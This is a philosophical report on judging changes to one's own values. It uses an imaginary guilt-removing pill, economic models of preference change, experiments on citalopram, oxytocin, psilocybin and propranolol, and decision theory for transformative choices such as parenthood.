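# Judging changes to one's own values: conscience-altering enhancement and rapid technological change

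## Values, conscience and the ways they change

People's values change over their lifetimes, and most people have opinions about which of their own changes were for the better. Those opinions become hard to trust when a change also affects the judgment people use to form them. This problem is greatest with moral enhancement, the attempt to make a person morally better (in this report, mainly by acting on the brain). It also arises, less visibly, when a new technology changes what people care about before they have had time to think it over.

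An imaginary pill, the guilt drug, isolates the problem by weakening guilt while leaving factual beliefs and reasoning intact. Suppose Daniel promised to help his brother move house, went to a concert instead, and has slept badly for a month. After taking the pill, he still knows that he made the promise and that his brother hurt his back carrying a wardrobe alone, and he can still follow an argument about promises. But what he did no longer troubles him, and when his wife asks whether he regrets taking the pill, he truthfully says no.

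Last month, Daniel might have thought that taking the pill was a mistake, but he was then feeling the guilt he wanted to be rid of. Now he thinks it wasn't a mistake, but he would be just as content if the pill had made him a worse brother as if it had cured him of a pointless torment. The same problem arises with a pill that strengthens guilt. A man who cheerfully breaks promises takes it, finds his former self callous, and is glad of the change. If people who take either pill end up satisfied, we can't use their satisfaction to judge which pill did good.

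### Values, preferences and conscience

A value, as the term is used here, is something a person treats as important in judging options and in how they live. It is more stable than a passing wish, so Daniel can value his family even on days when he would rather not phone them. A preference is narrower. It is a ranking of one option over another, such as helping with the move over going to the concert. Many preferences rest on other preferences, and those that don't are fundamental preferences.

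Conscience means the dispositions by which a person judges their own acts right or wrong and feels guilt, remorse or restraint accordingly. For example, Daniel can judge that breaking the promise would be wrong, feel guilt in advance at the thought of his brother waiting, and feel remorse afterwards. Any of these can move him to turn down the ticket or to ring up and apologise.

They usually occur together, but not always. A woman who has left a strict church may feel guilty about working on a Sunday even though she no longer thinks it is wrong. A man may know that he shouldn't read his daughter's diary, feel bad about it beforehand, and read it anyway. Someone else may make a cruel remark at lunch without hesitation and feel terrible about it by evening.

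"A drug that weakens guilt" could describe several drugs. If it removed only remorse, Daniel would still feel guilt as a warning before he acts, so he would keep most of his promises and forgive himself for breaking the rest. If it removed only the guilt he feels beforehand, he would break promises freely and suffer after each one. The guilt drug dulls both feelings and, at least at first, leaves his moral judgement intact. Real drugs and devices have less clear-cut effects. If people's moral judgements depend partly on how acts feel to them, Daniel's judgement may weaken too, and he will then have lost the part of his conscience he could have used to notice that something was missing.

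### Four kinds of change

Most changes in what people want are nothing like swallowing this pill. In *Premise one*, an essay on whether human values can change, Ammann (2023) imagines someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box close by because they believe it contains some. When they learn that the box is empty, they lose interest in it. The new fact has changed a derived preference but not the liking for chocolates.

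People also change their minds through moral reasoning. Ammann's Clara at first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and later comes to think that it also rules out deceiving people with true statements. She might have reached this view by asking herself what was wrong with lying.

Habit or surroundings can change a person's values even when the person doesn't reason at all. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes a poor person who slowly grows rich, stops caring about how things affect the poor, and becomes very attentive to luxury, without forgetting any facts about poverty.

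The last kind of change is direct alteration of the brain, as when a father comes home from hospital after a blow to the head with less patience for his children and isn't bothered by it. The guilt drug is another example.

The boundaries are not sharp. A sociable man opens a letter telling him that his closest friend has died, and he permanently loses his taste for company. The letter gave him information, but that information was no reason to think less of company. It changed him through its emotional impact. Such cases can be sorted by whether the new fact supports the new preference through something the person already cared about, as it does in the example of the empty box but not in that of the letter.

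### Why fundamental preferences make the difference

Give Daniel another moving day and another concert ticket, and put rough numbers on what moves him. Staying to help scores zero.

| Daniel's situation | Hearing the concert | Letting his brother down | Total for going | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | +5 | −8 | −3 | Helps |
| He learns that his brother has hired movers | +5 | 0 | +5 | Goes |
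| He takes a pill that removes guilt altogether | +5 | no longer counts | +5 | Goes |

Learning about the movers and taking the pill lead Daniel to the same behaviour, but they differ when judged by the weights he started with. If his brother has hired movers, going scores +5 on the old weights too, so the old Daniel can approve of the new choice. If Daniel has taken the pill, going scores +5 on the new weights but still −3 on the old ones, and he has no third set of weights to decide between them.

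This is why only a change in fundamental preferences raises the full problem. When a derived preference changes, the preference underneath it stays the same and can be used to test the change, as when someone opens the yellow box to see what is inside. Clara's case falls in between. She can check her new view of honesty against reasons she already accepted, provided that her sense of what counts as a good reason has not changed.

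The table borrows its structure from Dietrich and List. In their model an option has a position on many dimensions, of which only some move the person at a given time. Call the set of those dimensions S. The person's utility for an option x is then

uₛ(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over every dimension j in S,

where xⱼ is the option's position on dimension j and vⱼ is the value the person gives to that position. They prove that, for well-behaved rankings and at least three dimensions that can matter, preferences take this form exactly when they meet two conditions. The person is indifferent between options that differ on nothing that currently moves them. And when a dimension starts or stops counting, the ranking of two options changes only if the options differ on that dimension.

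In the model, taking the pill removes a dimension from S but doesn't change Daniel's beliefs about where each option stands on that dimension, which is what made the guilt drug so odd. The model doesn't fit the case perfectly, because it counts a dimension either in full or not at all. A pill that shrank the −8 to −2 would have to change the value function, which the model holds fixed.

### The case for fixed tastes

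Some economists would reply that Daniel's fundamental preferences have not changed, because nobody's do. The classic statement of this view is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), which compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains because both stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone. In their theory, people want market goods only as inputs, which they combine with time and skill to produce what they fundamentally want. Only the cost of producing it changes.

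Stigler and Becker say that someone who hears good music and comes to want more of it has become more skilled at listening, rather than acquired a stronger taste for music. That skill makes each further hour of listening yield more appreciation. Heroin has the opposite effect. Each dose reduces the user's capacity to produce euphoria later, so the same euphoria requires more heroin. If the user's demand for euphoria barely falls in response, the user takes more and more heroin and gets less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker explain fashion in a similar way, saying that shoppers have always wanted social distinction and only the clothes that deliver it have changed.

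The same explanation extends to Daniel if we suppose that he has always wanted peace of mind. He used to get it by keeping promises, which took effort, and now he can get it from a pill. He breaks more promises for the same reason that people walk less when bus fares fall. On this view, the guilt drug is just an easier way to get what he always wanted, so there is no change of values to judge.

But then anyone who cares about peace of mind should want the pill, and surely many people would refuse it. They don't want to let their brothers down, and the pill wouldn't help their brothers. An economist can answer that these people also want self-respect, which the pill would reduce. Perhaps it would, but a reply of this kind is always available. Ammann objects that it can explain any choice and therefore explains nothing: if Garry comes to love poetry and we say he was after pleasure all along,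 we still have no idea whether he will take to jazz.

A more direct reply is that if preferences are brain states, then heroin, which alters the brain, probably changes preferences as well as the cost of euphoria. Dietrich and List add that considerations can stop motivating people as well as start motivating them. Such a loss of motivation is hard to describe as learning, since the newly rich man in their example still knows everything he knew before.

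Stigler and Becker claim only that one may "usefully" treat tastes as stable. They concede that the thesis does not allow direct proof, and they ask readers to judge it by its results in economics. An economist might use that assumption to forecast cigarette sales very well without having shown anything about what smokers value. The mathematics of choice does not require the assumption either. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) sets out one model in which only information changes, another in which prior beliefs change too, and a more general one in which fundamental desires can change.

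The fixed-tastes view remains useful only as a warning that people's behavior can change without a change in their values. A man who stops visiting his mother may have stopped caring about her, or his work schedule may have changed.

Ammann argues that values are malleable. She counts a change as genuine only if it could have gone another way, since otherwise one might say that a hidden value was merely unfolding. Children's values seem to change in this sense. A child who hates violence may grow into a pacifist, or into an adult who wants a strong state because it keeps the peace, and the early feeling doesn't determine which. Her main, more general argument is that human minds are limited and start without a complete picture of the world, so people keep meeting situations towards which they have no attitude yet, and forming one changes their values. New means of contraception, for example,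 changed attitudes about sex, marriage and the social role of women.

The argument is persuasive about values being filled in to cover new situations, but weaker about other changes. People can often meet a new situation by applying an old value to it. Ammann would count many such cases as change, because her definition includes refining or adding a value as well as replacing one. That definition is reasonable. But Daniel lost an attitude he already had, without meeting a new situation that called for a new one.

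### Before, during and after

Daniel could judge the pill before he takes it, while it takes effect, or afterwards, and at each point he lacks something he needs.

Before a treatment that removes guilt, a man's conscience is intact, but he has never lived without guilt and can only guess what he will care about when he does. He is also judging the treatment with the conscience it would alter. If he has crushing scruples, he might refuse a pill that would only help him, because taking it feels like another betrayal.

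If the pill works over several weeks, Daniel's standard changes while he is judging by it. One week he thinks a forgotten birthday matters, and a week later he doesn't. He cannot tell by introspection whether he has reached a better view or the drug has changed his mind. A diary would help him see that he had changed, but he would judge its entries with his newer conscience.

After taking the pill, he knows what life without guilt is like. He remembers feeling guilty, but the memory doesn't bring the feeling back, just as remembering seasickness doesn't make a person seasick. He can step back, consider his new motives and sincerely approve of them, which philosophers call reflective endorsement. But he judges those motives with the mind the pill has left him. His brother's conscience hasn't been altered, but his brother isn't neutral.

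### Value drift

Writers who worry about such changes often call them value drift, but they disagree about whether the term implies that the change is bad. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, defines it as any change in the values of a person or community, including desirable changes. The *value drift* entry on LessWrong, a related forum, adds that the change often happens in ways nobody originally intended.

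Nesov's *Value Deathism* is much harsher. It responds to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the economist Robin Hanson, who accept that our descendants' values will depart from ours as ours departed from our ancestors'. Nesov compares them to people who cannot avoid death and so talk themselves into liking it. He argues that if later people hold other values, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been. He thinks this is equally true of sudden and gradual change, although gradual change is easier to excuse.

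Nesov's readers replied that values have always changed, but not all of their examples support their case. One points out that our ancestors condemned lending at interest and would change their minds if they saw a modern economy. As in the yellow box example, a derived preference gives way to a fact, which Nesov has no reason to oppose. Another asks whether anyone is worse off for having come to value sex at puberty. That asks people to judge the change after it has happened, and the takers of both pills would pass the same test.

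One reader gives a better reply, saying that his present values include a wish for later decisions to be made by people who have seen what the future is like. If so, fulfilling his present values requires some change, and the loss Nesov describes is limited to changes that this wish does not cover. Ammann thinks a total ban on change would be worse than pointless, because a creature that could form no new values would be stuck whenever it met something new.

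It seems best to define value drift in a way that leaves open whether the result is better or worse. Here it means a change in values that the person has not assessed, or would not approve of by their earlier values. The newly rich man has drifted in this sense. Another of Dietrich and List's characters, a racist who gives up his racism after befriending a neighbour of another race, may have drifted too, if he never considered how he was changing. Daniel may have thought hard about losing his guilt over the concert and approved of losing it, in which case that change is not drift. But it would be drift if a year later he had also stopped thinking that promises matter, which he never considered when he took the pill.

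## Drugs and devices that alter conscience

Daniel's pill is not on sale, but some drugs already in pharmacies slightly shift moral judgement and behaviour, at least for a few hours. The best-studied of them makes people more reluctant to do harm, so it weakly resembles the pill that strengthens guilt. The main candidate for weakening conscience is a blood-pressure tablet.

### Citalopram and the reluctance to harm

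Citalopram is an antidepressant that makes serotonin, a chemical nerve cells release to signal to one another, act for longer by stopping the cells from reabsorbing it. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) gave citalopram to healthy volunteers, 24 of them according to NEJM Clinician. Bownds (2010), in *Serotonin regulates our moral judgements*, says they received a single high dose. Each volunteer also took a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on noradrenaline instead, without knowing which was which.

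The volunteers judged dilemmas in which harming one person would save several. They were less likely to accept the harm on citalopram than on either of the other treatments, but only when the harm was vivid and personal, such as pushing a man in front of a train. Citalopram did not change their judgments about flipping a switch that sends the train towards him. Atomoxetine improved their attention but did not change their moral judgments.

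*How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) adds that almost all of the effect came from volunteers who scored high on an empathy questionnaire. Splitting 24 people into two groups leaves very few in each, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, the drug has the least effect on people with low empathy, whose consciences most need strengthening.

The volunteers also played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. On citalopram, the volunteers rejected fewer unfair offers. The researchers attributed this to the same dislike of harming people, since a rejection costs the proposer money. Crockett later lost confidence in such games as a measure of morality. In the talk *The Neuroscience of Moral Decision Making*, Crockett (2014)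 reports that people punish unfair players heavily even when the offender will never find out, which looks more like spite than upholding a norm.

Another problem is that the dilemmas usually ask whether it is acceptable to do something unpleasant. A drug that merely made people hold back would therefore produce more "no" answers without strengthening their conscience. Siegel and Crockett describe an experiment in which negative emotion made people more likely to say "no" both when asked whether it was permissible to harm one person to save many and when asked whether it was permissible to refuse.

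Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making*, dealt with this problem in an experiment with real pain. They gave 89 healthy people either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo. Another 86 received either 150 mg of levodopa, which raises dopamine in the brain, or a placebo. Each person made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks for either themselves or an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out. Sometimes people had to act to add shocks and sometimes to remove them, so the researchers could detect whether a drug only discouraged action.

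The researchers then estimated how heavily each person weighed pain against money. Leaving out a correction for people's extra dislike of losses, the value of switching from one option to the other is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs,

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks and κ is the person's aversion to harm. Someone with a κ of zero would accept any number of shocks for a penny. As κ approaches 1, the person will give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. Dietrich and List's model has no such sliding weight.

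The results below are converted into money. The levodopa figures come from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Psychiatric drugs can affect moral decisions about willingness to harm*.

| What people took | Price of sparing oneself a shock | Price of sparing a stranger a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram, 30 mg | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa, 150 mg | 35p | 35p |

Over the session, people on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for strangers and 30 fewer for themselves than people on placebo did. A general reluctance to act could not explain the difference. The drug didn't change how much pain people could stand, and it had a larger effect on lighter people, who received more of it per kilogram.

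Citalopram raised the amount of money people would give up to prevent their own pain about as much as the amount they would give up to prevent a stranger's. Conscience is supposed to restrain people from wronging others, and this effect looks more like wariness of pain, whoever feels it. Crockett and colleagues similarly suggest that serotonin affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general.

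Levodopa's effect was closer to weakening conscience. People on placebo wanted about 10p more to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. On levodopa that difference disappeared, and people gave the stranger ten more shocks on average. The evidence is thin, however. The change in the difference between the two prices was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and neither price changed significantly on its own. A direct test of whether the two drugs affected that difference differently was also not significant (p = 0.15).

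### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social attachment, once looked like the more promising drug. Its reputation comes largely from results in the trust game, which *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes. One player decides how much money to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who had taken oxytocin through the nose sent more.

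Other researchers struggled to replicate the effect. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, used a different test, in which participants put confidential information in an envelope and show their trust by how open they leave it. An earlier experiment with this test had found one of the largest effects of oxytocin on any behaviour. Lane and colleagues found no significant effect in two attempts, one with 95 people. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one.

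According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a review of the field, six attempts to repeat Kosfeld's result had failed by 2015. The original study's senior author then joined a large replication. The team registered its plan before collecting data so that nobody could search for a favourable analysis afterwards. When Declerck and colleagues published the results in 2020, they reported that the simple, general claim that oxytocin increases trust no longer stands. Oxytocin may still increase trust in some people or settings.

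Even a successful replication would have shown less than enthusiasts hoped. Someone who hands more money to a stranger has become more trusting, and perhaps easier to cheat, but not necessarily more trustworthy.

### Psilocybin and personality

Psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, may change people for much longer. *Is there room for ethics of authenticity in psilocybin research?* (Jerotic, 2025) discusses placebo-controlled work by Godfrey and colleagues in which healthy volunteers became less neurotic and more agreeable after a single dose. The drop in neuroticism depended partly on how meaningful they found the experience and how much they dreaded losing their sense of self. Other research suggests that the effects of one dose can last for years.

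Jerotic asks for caution because the findings don't agree. Early studies at Johns Hopkins University found that people became more open to experience but showed no reliable change in neuroticism. Agreeableness is the trait closest to conscience, but it is not very close, since an agreeable person may still break promises.

Participants' expectations are a further difficulty. A placebo controls for them only if people can't tell what they have taken, and someone who has hallucinated for an hour usually can. If he has also heard that psilocybin makes people kinder, he may report that he has become kinder. Even without that expectation, a higher self-rating could mean either that he treats people better or that he has started rating himself more generously.

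### The distance to the guilt drug

All of this falls far short of Daniel's pill, whose effect is strong, lasting and confined to guilt. In her talk, Crockett calls the effects of brain chemicals on moral decisions "really small" and warns that the published literature probably contains many false positives. She says morality pills are very far off and may never arrive.

The rise from 44p to 73p is small compared with how much people vary in what they will do for money. The test results imply that the citalopram and placebo groups differed by only about half a standard deviation in their aversion to hurting strangers. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one on citalopram would be the more averse about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

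These experiments also tested single doses, whereas patients take citalopram for months. *Disease, Normality, and Current Pharmacological Moral Modification* points out that long-term use may not have the same moral effects as a single dose, and that a drug that raises a healthy person's serotonin above its usual level may only bring a depressed patient back to normal. Long-term use might even have the opposite effect. Jerotic notes that drugs of this type can leave people emotionally blunted, which is closer to Daniel's condition than anything in the shock experiment.

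The volunteers' judgments about runaway trains don't show whether they would have felt guilty afterwards. Serotonin also plays a part in sleep, appetite, pain and memory, so a drug that changes it throughout the brain can hardly affect guilt alone.

Brain damage can change moral judgement more visibly. Siegel and Crockett report that patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, are more willing to accept harming one person to save many. Devices have had less effect. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017), by Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, reviews evidence, mostly from contrived experiments, that using stimulation to disrupt certain brain regions can alter judgements about fairness and harm.

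They find more realistic evidence for drugs that curb impulses, such as methylphenidate (Ritalin) for violent offenders with attention deficit disorder and drugs that reduce sexual desire in sex offenders. A man on one of these drugs may behave much better without any change in what he thinks is wrong or feels guilty about.

### Blunting a guilty memory

Propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, blocks the action of stress hormones such as adrenaline. These hormones help fix emotional events in memory, which is one reason people remember a car crash better than the drive they took the day before. Larry Cahill and colleagues gave volunteers propranolol or a placebo an hour before showing them slides accompanied by either a dull story or a tragic one. Two weeks later, people on placebo remembered the tragic story in far more detail than the dull one. People on propranolol did not, although the tragic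 story had saddened them when they heard it.

Roger Pitman and colleagues then tried propranolol on emergency-room patients, most of whom had been in car accidents. The patients began taking the drug or a placebo within six hours of the event and continued for ten days. After a month, those who had taken propranolol had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress. By three months the two groups had similar symptoms, though the propranolol group had weaker physical reactions when reminded of the event.

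This was a small first trial. Its patients had been frightened rather than ashamed, and they took the drug soon after the event. Neither experiment tested whether propranolol affects guilty memories in the same way. If it does, Daniel would have had to take it at about the time of the concert, rather than after a month of bad sleep.

The US President's Council on Bioethics, in its 2003 report *Beyond Therapy*, asked what a stronger drug of this kind might do. Its best-known example is Lady Macbeth, who urges her husband to murder King Duncan and is later tormented by guilt. If the drug cured her guilt, the Council wrote, she would still be a murderess, but not the "conscience-stricken being even she could not help but be". The Council doubted that the person who felt better would be the same person. It also feared that criminals would take the drug after one crime and before the next, and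 so never have to face their consciences.

The Council also worried that dulling a memory could change a person's moral judgement, because people decide how bad an event was partly by how it feels to remember it. In its imagined case, a man who sees a murder and takes a drug to numb the memory may later say that he was there and it wasn't so terrible. A drug taken to ease his feelings would then have changed his moral opinion without giving him any reason to change it. Cahill's experiment doesn't confirm this, because it tested what people remembered and not how bad they thought it was.

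Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, rejects the worry about identity because a person's character can change a great deal while she remains the same individual. Lady Macbeth without guilt is still the woman who wanted Duncan dead, which is why we can still blame her for it.

He still thinks something has gone wrong, and he separates two versions of the case. In the first, Lady Macbeth has forgotten the murder, so she has a false picture of her own life. In the second, she remembers it perfectly and doesn't care. Here she has gone wrong by interfering with her own disposition to respond to what she did, when she had good reason to respond, rather than by believing something false.

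Erler makes the same point with a gentler example. Elisabeth was bullied at school and still avoids her old classmates, none of whom has apologised. Her resentment doesn't stop her from living well, but she envies a friend who has shrugged off similar treatment. She takes a drug that blunts the memories, forgives everyone and is happier. Erler thinks her choice is inauthentic, because her resentment was a fitting response to how they treated her. He counts this as a significant moral reason against using the drug in this way.

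This is a better objection to the guilt drug than the one about identity. Daniel let his brother down and has reason to feel bad about it. But a month of sleepless nights may be more than the offence deserves. If so, someone who wants his guilt to fit the offence would favour reducing it, though not removing it. That requires judging how much guilt is fitting, and the pill makes Daniel worse at judging this.

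### The argument over moral enhancement

Drugs sometimes weaken emotions that most people would be glad to lose. In *A Debate about Moral Enhancement* (Harris and Savulescu, 2015), the philosopher Julian Savulescu cites a finding by his student Sylvia Terbeck that propranolol reduced unconscious racial bias. Suppose a man believes in treating everyone equally but tenses up whenever a black stranger sits beside him. If the drug helps him relax, he has lost an emotion and seems no worse for it.

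In 2008, Thomas Douglas used such cases in an influential defence of moral enhancement. On his definition, people morally enhance themselves when they change themselves in a way that can reasonably be expected to give them better motives than they would otherwise have had. Philosophers disagree about which motives are good, but Douglas doesn't need to settle that. Some emotions, such as a strong aversion to a racial group or an impulse towards violence, interfere with good motives on almost any moral view, so weakening them would count as an improvement.

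He was arguing against the claim that enhancing oneself by biomedical means is always wrong. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, explain why his argument was awkward for people who made that claim. They had objected that enhancement was unfair or harmful to others, but a person who becomes more moral presumably treats others better.

Douglas concludes that moral enhancement is sometimes permissible, but this doesn't help much in deciding whether to weaken guilt. Some guilt interferes with good motives. A man may be so ashamed of missing his brother's move that he can't face him and never apologises. A pill that weakened his guilt might get him to phone. Daniel, however, might have phoned because he felt guilty, and the pill would remove his reason for doing so. The pill would be an enhancement for the first man but not for Daniel, and each would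 have to work out which case was his before taking it.

In *Moral Neuroenhancement*, Douglas later joined Earp and Savulescu in conceding that turning a single emotion up or down is unreliable. They point out that more empathy doesn't always make a better person. People will send money to save one child they have read about and ignore a larger number they haven't, and counsellors who feel every client's pain can become too exhausted to help. The three would rather strengthen the ability to feel empathy when a situation calls for it and to set it aside when it doesn't. None of the drugs tested here has been shown to do that.

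John Harris, a philosopher who supports many other kinds of enhancement, is more doubtful. In his debate with Savulescu, he worries that the available drugs would make people kinder to those in front of them at the expense of those far away. He also thinks a mother needs to be capable of rage if someone attacks her child. Savulescu replies that these worries apply to our present dispositions too. Empathy among American college students has fallen over thirty years, he says, and nobody has shown that either the old level or the new one is right. According to *Normal Human Variation*, Harris and his co-author Sarah Chan regard education, example and moral reasoning as the most reliable methods available. Yet Harris agrees with Savulescu that there could be good reasons to make a safe and effective moral enhancement compulsory, as schooling is.

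Harris's best-known objection is that a drug that made wrongdoing impossible would take away our freedom. He borrows a line from *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes human beings able to stand but free to fall, and argues that there is no virtue in doing right if one could not have done wrong. Savulescu, writing with Ingmar Persson, answers that moral enhancement could instead give more people the motives that decent people already have, and we don't call a woman unfree because she would never consider robbing her neighbour. He adds that freedom is only one value among others, and that losing some of it might be worthwhile to prevent some terrible harms. Savulescu's answer seems right about any drug we know of. The volunteers on citalopram could still choose to shock a stranger, and they often did if they were paid enough.

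### Who would take it

Many people wouldn't want a drug of this kind even if it worked. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people which traits they would be willing to enhance with a drug. The participants were much more reluctant to change traits they saw as fundamental to who they were than traits such as memory. Their moral views predicted which drugs they would ban, but not which they would take themselves.

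Moral views mattered more in a study of devices. Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation technology*, asked 1,142 people in Germany about imaginary devices that connect the brain to a computer. The devices differed in the ability they served (movement, the senses or thinking) and in whether they restored or improved it. These differences affected people's willingness to use a device only by changing how morally acceptable they found it. None of the devices altered a moral trait, so the study can't show whether people would accept one that made them kinder or less prone to guilt.

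The reluctance that Riis and colleagues found was also easy to shift. When an advertisement said a drug would let people be who they really were, participants no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits. So a man might refuse a pill advertised as making him kinder but buy the same pill if it were advertised as letting his natural kindness show, even though he had learned nothing new about its effects.

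## Whether present or future values should decide

Someone considering a drug that would change his conscience could judge it by the values he has now or by the values the drug would give him. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who has the same problem without a drug. He is a socialist who will inherit large estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he suspects that he will lose his ideals as he gets older and richer. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

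Suppose twenty years pass and he asks her to revoke it. He is calm and well informed, and he thinks he was foolish as a young man. If she refuses, she overrules her husband as he is now for the sake of the young man who, by his own account, is gone. If she agrees, she breaks a promise he asked for because he expected to make this request.

The usual theory of rational choice doesn't settle whether present or future values should decide. Under this theory, you list the possible outcomes of each option, give each a number (its utility) for how much you value it, multiply that by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the one with the highest total. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The choice depends on how likely you think rain is, how much you mind getting wet and how much you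 mind carrying things. The walk won't change how much you mind getting wet or carrying things, so it makes no difference whether you use your values from the start of the walk or the end.

Daniel's choice depends on whether his present or future preferences decide. He gives life without guilt a low number today and would give it a high one after taking the guilt drug. "Choose what you most prefer" means refusing the drug if it refers to his preferences today, and taking it if it refers to those he would have next month. According to Pettigrew (2021), *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, the difficulty is that the standard theory does not seem to specify which preferences to use.

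### Big decisions

Edna Ullmann-Margalit called choices of this kind "big decisions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, she meant choices that alter the core of who someone is, perhaps irrevocably, so that a different person emerges. Emigrating and having a child are standard examples. She thought such choices are not subject to the ordinary demands of rationality, because they change the beliefs and desires that a rational choice would have to rest on.

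Even an ordinary career choice can change a person's values. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer for the council. She values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions, and would currently find police work frustrating. But people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now, but only because it will have changed what she wants from a job.

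L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people like Aneri have an earlier problem, which is that they don't know what they are choosing. Her main example is having a first child. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* sets out the argument in steps. To compare having a child with remaining childless, a woman needs to know how good life as a parent would be for her. According to Paul, she would normally find out by imagining herself in each life. But nobody can know what it is like to be a parent before becoming one, and statistics about other parents are too coarse to show what it would be like for her. She therefore can't put a number on how good parenthood would be for her, so she can't calculate which option is better.

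Several philosophers have replied that she can know how good an experience would be without knowing what it would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks into it has a good experience they can't describe, and that is reason enough to look. Pettigrew treats the missing number as another uncertainty. Suppose 40% of parents who were once like this woman value parenthood at 2 and the other 60% value it at 4. She can then use the expected value, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. Paul answers that a woman who relies on other people's numbers isn't choosing authentically, since the value should come from her.

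She may not need the number. Reuter and Messerli divide the choice into criteria and give each a weight. In Strohmaier and Messerli's illustration, her partner's wishes count for 40% and entirely favour a child, money counts for 35% and favours neither option, and what parenthood would be like counts for 25% and is unknown. Leaving out the unknown criterion, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted wholly against having a child, the score for not having one would rise only to 0.425, still below 0.575. Reuter and Messerli found that the people they surveyed gave the experience a modest weight. Their critics suspect that people give it little weight because it is hard to assess, not because they care little about it.

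Paul's own solution is to ask whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one would become. Strohmaier and Messerli object that she requires an authentic choice to rest on imagining the outcomes, but wanting to discover something doesn't involve imagining it. It would also be a strange way to decide whether to take the guilt drug. Daniel may be curious about life without guilt, but his brother could reasonably ask why that should decide the matter.

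Daniel could also ask people who have already taken the pill. They would tell him they are glad they took it, and he might have every reason to believe them. He would then know roughly what his later attitude would be, but not whether to be guided by it.

### Going by present values

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that before taking the pill, Daniel values taking it at 2 and refusing it at 8. If he takes it, he will value having taken it at 9. If he refuses, his values won't change, so he will still value having refused at 8.

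Yoaav Isaacs thinks the standard theory does give an answer here. Daniel should use the values he has when he chooses, and since 8 is greater than 2, he should refuse. One argument for this rule is that choosing rationally is finding the means to one's own ends, and an end Daniel hasn't yet adopted isn't his. The dispute is old. MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, contrasts Hume, for whom reasons depend on a person's desires and can change with them, with Thomas Nagel, for whom the reasons behind rational action are timeless.

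A person who decides by present values can still care about the future. Strohmaier and Messerli describe Luke, who learns that he will one day prefer fishing to work and starts saving for his retirement. He already cares about what his older self will want, so counting those wishes separately would count them twice. But if Luke instead despised the idea of an idle old age, he might save less so that his older self would have to keep working. Under Isaacs's rule, that would not be irrational.

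The rule seems most attractive in cases of temptation. Pettigrew wants to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once he logs on he will want thirty, and that he will regret spending thirty afterwards. We side with his earlier preference, but the later one lasts only half an hour. Neither the guilt drug's effect nor the Russian's change of heart wears off.

A more serious objection is that if present values always decide, a callous man has the same reason to keep his conscience as a kind man does. For example, a man who cheerfully breaks promises will refuse a pill that strengthens guilt, because by his present values he has nothing to gain from it. That may be a correct account of what is rational for the callous man and the kind man, but it doesn't help someone who wonders whether his present conscience is any good.

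### Going by later values

The opposite rule, that future values should decide, is appealing because the later self will have to live with the result. A man who adopts a child despite his doubts, and comes to love her, is unlikely to think he should have listened to those doubts.

But the choice itself may have produced his approval. Pettigrew imagines a man who firmly doesn't want to adopt a child. His government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he gives in. A few months later he loves the child so much that when he learns of the government's methods, he is glad it used them. The methods therefore pass a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without removing any options. Their test accepts a nudge if the person nudged approves of it afterwards. Yet the government has plainly treated him badly. In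 *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew looks for a better test that takes account of a person's different selves.

Later approval can be a poor guide even when it is sincere and nobody has been manipulated. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and won't wish she had had a different one. Surely this gives her no reason to conceive now.

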